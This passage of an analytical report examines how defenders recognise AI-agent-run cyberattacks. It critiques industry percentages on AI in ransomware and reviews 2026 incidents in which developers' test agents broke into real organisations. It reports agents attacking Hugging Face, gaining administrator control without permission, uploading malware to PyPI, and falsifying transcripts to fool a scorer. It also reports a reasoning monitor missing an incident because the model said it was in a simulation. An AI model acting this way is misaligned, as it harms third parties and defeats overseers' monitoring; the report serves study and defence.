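Comments in code are common but are weaker evidence of who ran the attack. Amazon's researchers recognised AI-written scripts by comments that only repeated the name of the function below them, and by more attention to formatting than to functionality. They were probably right, but a person carried out that attack. The comments in JADEPUFFER's code are somewhat better evidence of an agent because they explained one-off commands, for example by noting which "high-ROI" databases to delete. A person has little reason to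 annotate such commands, but might paste them, comments included, from a chatbot. As more attackers have models write their scripts, comments like these will become weaker evidence of an agent. An operator can also tell the model to leave them out.

Invented details have the same weakness. JADEPUFFER's ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is a working wallet with 737 transactions, and Clark can't rule out that the operator controls it. In the May attack, the agent asked for a database table called "credential", which Clark thinks was a guess. But the agent had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there, unless that request failed. Even a detail that was certainly invented shows only that a model wrote the text.

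Activity with no daily rhythm would be another possible sign of an agent, but scripts also run around the clock, and a gang can work in shifts. An agent-run attack may well have a daily rhythm, because the agent stops when its operator stops work. In Mexico, where the attacker sent a prompt for every five commands, the activity would presumably have followed the attacker's working hours. Detecting a rhythm also takes days of records, and Sysdig's May attack lasted only 69 minutes.

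The best evidence of an AI agent that a victim can collect is probably a reaction to planted text, which Palisade looked for with its honeypot, especially when combined with the attacker's pace. Sysdig had both in the JADEPUFFER case, so an agent is very likely even without the operator's logs.

### Check Point and Google

In July 2026 the security company Check Point reported that AI had run attacks autonomously over the previous twelve months, with thousands of commands in dozens of sessions and "minimal human direction". Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* summarises these findings from Check Point's annual report on AI security. Check Point's claim is much stronger than Google's in September, when Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines.

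Much of this disagreement is about how much the AI does. Check Point's claim is true if agents execute most of the steps in some attacks, as they did in the Mexican case. Google's statement was about systems that need no person at all, most likely for finding and exploiting flaws. The Mexican attack doesn't contradict that statement, because a person directed it throughout.

Dream's account of the Taiwan case comes closer to contradicting Google's statement, since Dream published it first. Both could still be true, because Google was reporting what its own researchers had observed, and the agents in Taiwan got in partly by guessing passwords.

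Check Point's wording is still too strong in places. Its description of thousands of commands in dozens of sessions sounds very much like the Mexican attack, which had 5,317 commands and 34 sessions. If Check Point meant that attack, it shouldn't have called the direction minimal, because there were 1,088 prompts. Check Point Research's May digest also uses Bissa Scanner as an example of AI becoming part of the attack itself, although the digest describes the AI as one step removed from the break-ins.

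Google's caution can lead readers to underestimate the role of agents, because an agent could do nearly all the work between a person's approvals without the pipeline being fully autonomous. Google's claim would be true even if agents ran half of all break-ins with a person approving each important step, while Check Point's would be true even if they ran only one in ten thousand.

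## Industry percentages for attacks that involve AI

A reliable percentage would settle much of the disagreement between Check Point and Google, but the percentages that security companies publish range from the 0.0001% that Reworr calculated for the Palisade honeypot to 84% of ransomware attacks. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each company counts as AI involvement and the total it divides that count by.

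### Counting every attack by a labelled group

Researchers can reach a high figure by labeling a whole criminal group as an AI user and then counting all of its attacks. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* for 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. They attributed 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups, and in their summary they restated this as AI driving 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two at the security company Safe Security.

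The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The figure therefore depends on how those eight groups were labeled, and nobody had to check whether AI played a part in any particular attack. LockBit alone carried out 815 of the attacks, and without its label the share would fall to 52%.

The evidence for most of the labels is poor. Siegel and colleagues cite advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. The source for a fifth group, Akira, is a prediction that it would use AI in 2025. The most relevant source is a Check Point Research article about FunkSec's use of AI. If FunkSec were the only group with the label,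 the share would be 74 attacks out of 2,811, or 2.6%.

Siegel and colleagues also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered. Both programs spread in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, and followed fixed rules to copy themselves from machine to machine.

The paper is dated April 2025. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the paper's figure as the share of attacks "powered by artificial intelligence". Security researchers criticized the paper at the end of October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods. MIT then took the paper off its website and said that a revised version was on the way, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

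Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's further claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Beaumont's reason was that companies that respond to break-ins keep finding that attackers use stolen passwords or flaws in unpatched devices. But how an attacker got in doesn't show whether a model helped. The FortiGate attacker, for example, tried common passwords while following plans that a model had written. Beaumont's conclusion is also out of date, since Sysdig described an agent-run ransomware attack in July 2026. The paper's figure is still wrong, because most of its labels had no evidence.

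### An 89% rise from an unknown base

The best-known figure in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) also depends on how the security company labels groups. Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. This is a growth rate, so it doesn't show what share of all attacks those groups carried out. If the total number of attacks didn't change, their share could have risen from 1% to 1.9%, or from 40% to 76%.

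CrowdStrike's executive summary doesn't define "AI-enabled" or give the number of groups with the label, out of the 281 it tracks. It does give four examples:

- Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, invents job applicants with AI and uses a coding assistant to keep the jobs they get.
- Punk Spider runs AI-written scripts during attacks.
- Renaissance Spider translates its lures with AI.
- Fancy Bear, also known as APT28, uses malware that asks a model for commands.

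None of these examples involves an agent running the attack. The number of incidents rose 16% to 134% for all four groups.

As worded, the 89% covers all attacks by the labelled groups, including any that didn't involve AI. A group that carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025 would show an 89% rise even if it had used AI only to translate one email. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, writes instead that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, which needs evidence about individual attacks.

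CrowdStrike also reports that most of the groups that adopted AI increased their attacks. AI may well have helped them, but showing that would require knowing how much the other groups grew. Groups that were growing anyway could also be more likely to be labelled as AI users. Suppose each attack by a group that uses AI has a 5% chance of revealing that use. Researchers would have a 40% chance of noticing after ten attacks and a 62% chance after 19. So a group that nearly doubled its attacks would be more likely to get the label, even if AI had nothing to do with the increase.

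### What ransomware victims reported

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a share very similar to the one MIT had withdrawn a year earlier. The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), which used a different method. It surveyed 1,200 IT and security staff in nine countries, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

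Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) splits the 84% into two parts. Attackers used AI in 40% of cases and exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems in 44%. The second part consists of attacks on AI, so more than half of the 84% isn't evidence that attackers used AI.

The two parts add up to exactly 84%, which is the right total only if no victim reported both. The survey may have made people choose one. If they could choose both, the share of victims reporting at least one would be about 66% if the two were unrelated, or 44% if they overlapped completely.

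Semperis also switches between counting attacks and counting victims. It reports that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", but that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack. The two percentages can differ widely because 69% of the respondents had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If attackers used AI in 10% of attacks and every company suffered five attacks, 41% of companies would experience at least one attack involving AI.

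The French results raise more doubts. Clubic reports that attackers' AI was involved in only 1% of the French cases, and the victim's AI in 20%. If each country had the same number of respondents, the other eight would have to average about 45% for attackers' AI. Ransomware groups work across borders, so the difference probably reflects how respondents understood the question more than what attackers did. Every French respondent also reported several successful attacks in the past year, and 51% reported several in the same week. Those rates would be unusually high for ordinary companies, so some respondents may have counted attacks that others would have called unsuccessful.

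Victims also have little way of knowing the answer, since they never see what an attacker asked a model. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director who sits on Semperis' board, told CBS News that autonomous ransomware attacks were probably already happening. He may be right, but neither part of the 84% measures autonomous attacks.

In a survey with a different question, Proofpoint (2026) reported in July that 65% of organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. AI can only do that if the attacker used it, so Proofpoint's figure implies a much higher rate of use than the 40% that Semperis found three months later. Proofpoint links the effect to convincing phishing and impersonation. Victims can tell that an email was convincing, but that doesn't show that AI wrote it, because a skilled person could have.

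IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that over a quarter of organisations worldwide, and 22% in the UK, had experienced AI-generated attacks. The UK figure is a share of breaches in the headline but a share of organisations in the text.

### More cautious findings

Some security companies found much less. Securin (2026) studied 7,061 confirmed victims of 117 ransomware groups. It found that the groups commonly used AI to draft messages, translate, and fix scripts, but that AI was critical to carrying out only a small number of campaigns. Securin also sells security products, so it had no obvious reason to downplay the threat.

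In its data, three groups, Qilin, Akira and CL0P, were responsible for nearly 30% of the victims. Anyone who labelled only those three as AI users would therefore attribute nearly 30% of victims to groups that use AI, even if none of the other 114 groups had ever used it.

Channel Dive quotes the security company Malwarebytes as saying that "hands-on-keyboard intrusions still dominated" in 2025, although the year also brought the first confirmed AI-orchestrated attacks. People probably carried out most of those intrusions, but an agent's commands can look much like a person's, so an investigator could mistake some agent-run attacks for human ones. CrowdStrike describes a similar category, "interactive intrusions", as human-driven.

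Guru and colleagues supplied some of their results on misuse of Claude for the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual breach report, which many companies treat as a reference. If the same finding appears in both their work and the Verizon report, it is a single piece of evidence from Anthropic's logs, not independent confirmation.

The figures are easier to compare when separated into their parts:

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of | Who judged that AI was involved |
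|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 80.83% | Attacks by eight labelled groups | 2,811 ransomware attacks | The authors, group by group |
| CrowdStrike | 89% rise | Extra attacks by labelled groups in 2025 | The same category's attacks in 2024 | CrowdStrike, apparently group by group |
| Semperis | 84% | Attacks that used AI or exploited the victim's AI | Cases from 1,200 respondents | Victims |
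| Proofpoint | 65% | Organisations that said AI made the attack more effective | Surveyed organisations affected by ransomware | Victims |
| IBM | Over 25% | Organisations that reported AI-generated attacks | Organisations in the study | The organisations |
| Securin | "A small number" | Campaigns in which AI was critical | Campaigns it observed | Securin |

None of these companies published the share of attacks that an agent ran.

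### Three percentages from the same 100 attacks

To see how much the definition alone can change a percentage, suppose ten groups carry out 100 ransomware attacks. Group A sometimes uses a chatbot to write its phishing emails. Group B once used a model to translate a ransom note. Group C uses a model to write all its malware and has let an agent run three of its attacks. The other seven groups have never used AI.

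| Group | Attacks | By a group that has ever used AI | AI used in the attack | Agent ran the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Seven others | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80 (80%)** | **24 (24%)** | **3 (3%)** |

A company could truthfully publish any of the three totals as the share of attacks that involve AI. The first is the least stable, because group B's one translated note adds 30 points to it and only one point to the second. The first total will also approach 100% regardless of what agents do. If all attackers now use AI in some capacity, as John Hultquist assumes, it is already 100%.

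The 3% is the figure that matters for AI agents, but it is also the hardest to measure. If researchers recognised only one of the three attacks, they would report 1%. A survey could easily overestimate the figure, because false alarms soon outnumber such rare attacks. If the victims of all three attacks correctly blamed an agent, and the victims of one in ten of the other 97 wrongly blamed one too, the survey would report about 13%.

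The same attacks can also produce figures like CrowdStrike's and Palisade's. If groups A, B and C had carried out 42 attacks the year before, attacks by AI-enabled groups would have risen by 90%. If the ten groups' scripts had also made three million failed login attempts on servers, the three agent-run attacks would be 0.0001% of everything recorded.

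## Intrusions known to be by AI, and who noticed them

When a company blames AI for an attack, there is usually no way to check, because only the attacker knows whether AI was used. A few intrusions in 2026 are exceptions. In these cases, AI companies were testing their own models' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of real organisations. The companies have the agents' records, so we know that AI carried out the attacks and can ask whether the victims noticed an intruder and could tell it was an agent.

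### What Hugging Face recognised

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents being tested had discovered a way to message each other, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

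According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until Monday 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several weak signals together revealed the break-in. SANS notes that each early probe had been too minor to escalate.

It's less clear how quickly Hugging Face noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on 11 July. But the company's disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Perhaps the software raised an alarm over the weekend and nobody acted on it until Monday. That would explain why Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one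 reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Either way, Hugging Face took about two days at most to notice the attack.

Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system in its disclosure of 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it that OpenAI's models were involved. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face also correctly suspected that the harness came from security research, but it was wrong about the model. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model, but not a developer testing its own model.

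iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* lists the behaviour that convinced the defenders, based on a post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agents repeated actions that had already worked, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. They followed skilful moves with malformed, pointless commands, and the logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text. They also controlled their tools partly through Hugging Face's own platform, a clumsy route that the post-mortem's authors think no human would have taken. The authors accept that better models, or agents directed by experienced people, may not behave like this.

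Hugging Face also had the agent's own logs, which most victims never get. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions partly from those logs. According to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had used another company's server as a base, and Hugging Face got the logs from that server while it was stopping the attack. The first disclosure already mentions a full log of the attacker's actions, so Hugging Face probably had these records when it called the attacker an agent. The case therefore doesn't show whether Hugging Face could have identified the agent from the attack traffic alone.

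Hugging Face may also have missed less conspicuous intrusions. OpenAI reports that in May, during unrelated work, its agents used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials, once to look for a file and later to create a repository and a small web application. Hugging Face's July disclosure doesn't mention this activity, though the company may have noticed it and seen no reason to connect it with the July attack.

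### Why OpenAI noticed later

OpenAI had the agents' complete transcripts, but it noticed the attack a week after Hugging Face had stopped it. There had been earlier warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut that system down, and testing resumed two days later.

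The alert that finally led to the discovery came on 19 July, and was caused by agents breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not by the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company therefore had evidence pointing to the other before they shared their findings.

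Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI also found that the agents had broken into four accounts across four public services, and that it promised to notify the services' owners. Some of those owners presumably hadn't noticed the break-ins.

An AI developer can therefore have a full record of an attack and still not know about it for more than a week. But this doesn't show how many criminals OpenAI misses among its customers, because OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses on its products. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

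### Victims who didn't notice Claude

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. It notified the victims on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month hadn't detected anything.

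In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of an exercise. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security system detected the malware and removed the package after about an hour, but there is no sign that anyone realised an AI had written it.

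In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. If the model had picked 9,000 internet addresses at random, its chance of scanning any of Palisade's ten honeypots would have been only about one in 41,000.

Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, but the July review had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, about seven months after the intrusion. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter that passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. It found no other case as serious as these four.

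Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. Each run involved a single agent and took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, mostly using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. At least two organisations still failed to notice the intrusions. Of the three victims, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed. With so few victims, the true share that notice could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

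The difference between the victims is probably due largely to how noisy the attacks were. Hugging Face had hundreds of agents in its systems at once, and it also specialises in AI and uses AI to sort its alerts. An ordinary company with one agent in its network has much less suspicious activity to notice and fewer ways to detect it.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

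### How far the tests resemble criminal attacks

No criminal directed any of these agents. Nobody told them which companies to rob or what data to steal for sale, and nobody approved their steps. Hugging Face's chief science officer told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, which a thief would have little reason to do. Defenders who learn to spot this behaviour could miss an agent that goes straight for the customer database.

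Nobody had told the agents to hide from their victims, so victims would probably notice a careful criminal's agent less often. The OpenAI agents still encrypted many of their commands and some of the data they copied, though they left keys behind. They also worked out how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts.

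The number of these incidents can't be used to estimate how many criminals use agents. It depends on how many tests the companies run, how well they isolate them, and how thoroughly they check afterwards. If Anthropic had run twice as many tests with the same mistake in the setup, it might have had twice as many incidents, even if no more criminals were using agents.

### How each case came to light

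The table covers the known cases in which an agent took part, grouped by how people found out about them. Each honeypot project counts as one case, however many visits it recorded.

| Route of discovery | Cases | Number | First recognised as AI from attack traffic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Extortion with Claude Code; GTG-1002 espionage | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker's mistake | Mexican agencies; UAT-10147; Unit 42's attacker; Taiwan; Thailand; exploit_agent | 6 | 0 |
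| Victim's investigation, or recordings from an attacked machine | Hugging Face; the six-hour credential theft; Sysdig's two Marimo cases | 4 | 2, or 3 with Hugging Face |
| Honeypot | Palisade Research; Zenity Labs; Symantec; NebuSec; Pasquini and colleagues; JADEPUFFER (probably a honeypot) | 6 | 3 |
| Developer's audit | Four Claude incidents | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **22** | **5 or 6** |

The table leaves out incidents where it isn't clear who first noticed them. These include the Meta, Google and UK incidents and the attack that used Strix and HexStrike AI against a Japanese technology firm. The table also leaves out attacks in which AI only assisted. Counting the FortiGate and Bissa Scanner cases would bring the second row to eight.

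Attack traffic here means what an attacked machine receives. This excludes the agents' instructions that Zenity Labs and Symantec captured, and what NebuSec learned from the visitors' own machines.

Defenders first recognised the AI from attack traffic alone in five of 22 cases (23%), or in six if Hugging Face could have done so without the agent's logs. Counting Palisade's seven addresses, Zenity Labs' three operators and NebuSec's five sessions separately would raise the share to 11 of 34 (32%).

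Of the five cases, the three from honeypots relied on a trap, and in the two Marimo cases Clark inferred from the attacker's behaviour that it was an agent. Nobody has confirmed any of the five from the attacker's side. Hugging Face's judgement was confirmed that way, which is some reason to trust similar judgements, but one correct judgement can't show how often defenders mistake a person or a script for an agent.

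The table includes only attacks that someone recognised, so these percentages aren't detection rates. If defenders recognised five agents, the table would look the same whether they missed none or 5,000 that left no other trace.

### Estimating the unknown cases from overlaps

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, called capture–recapture. Suppose they catch 40 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish, and ten have marks. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, then the 40 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 200. The formula is

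N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total.

In principle this works for agent operators too. If developers found 20 in their logs, researchers found 15 through exposed servers, and three were on both lists, there would be about 20 × 15 / 3 = 100 operators. The two lists would cover 32 of them, leaving about 68 unknown.

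The real lists are far too short to estimate a total this way. Anthropic found the two cases in the first row of the table in its own logs, and researchers found the six in the second row through attackers' files. No case is in both rows, so m is zero and the formula gives no estimate. An overlap of zero also fits almost any total. If there had been only 20 operations and both searches had found theirs at random, they would have shared no cases 48% of the time. With 5,000 operations, that would happen 99.8% of the time.

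A common correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which avoids dividing by zero. It gives (3 × 7 / 1) − 1 = 20, but that figure only reflects how few cases each search found. The original formula would give 3 × 6 / 1 = 18 if Anthropic's ban of the accounts behind the Mexican attack counted as a second discovery. It shouldn't count, because the ban came after Gambit Security's investigation and the method requires the two searches to be independent.

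More cases wouldn't solve the problem if the two sources covered different attackers. For example, if the logs contained only careful users of Claude and the exposed servers belonged only to careless users of DeepSeek, the lists would never overlap, however many operators there were.

The opposite error happens when both sources catch the same easy targets. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 operators are careless enough to be found. Developers find 20 of those 50, researchers find 25, and 10 are on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 25 / 10 = 50, which leaves out the other 950.

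The Hugging Face attack appears in several sources, but they weren't independent. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face's help. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence company's automatic monitoring catalogued 544 of the agents' files during the attack. However, the agents had put those files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and the same monitoring might never see an ordinary criminal's files.

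Anthropic's two searches come closest to meeting the method's conditions, since both covered its own models' transcripts. The first found three incidents and the second found the same three plus a fourth, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. That suggests few serious incidents remain undiscovered in those transcripts. But the second search was partly a response to what the first had missed, and both may have missed the same kinds of incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. If both searches made that mistake, neither would find the incident, and the estimate would not include it.
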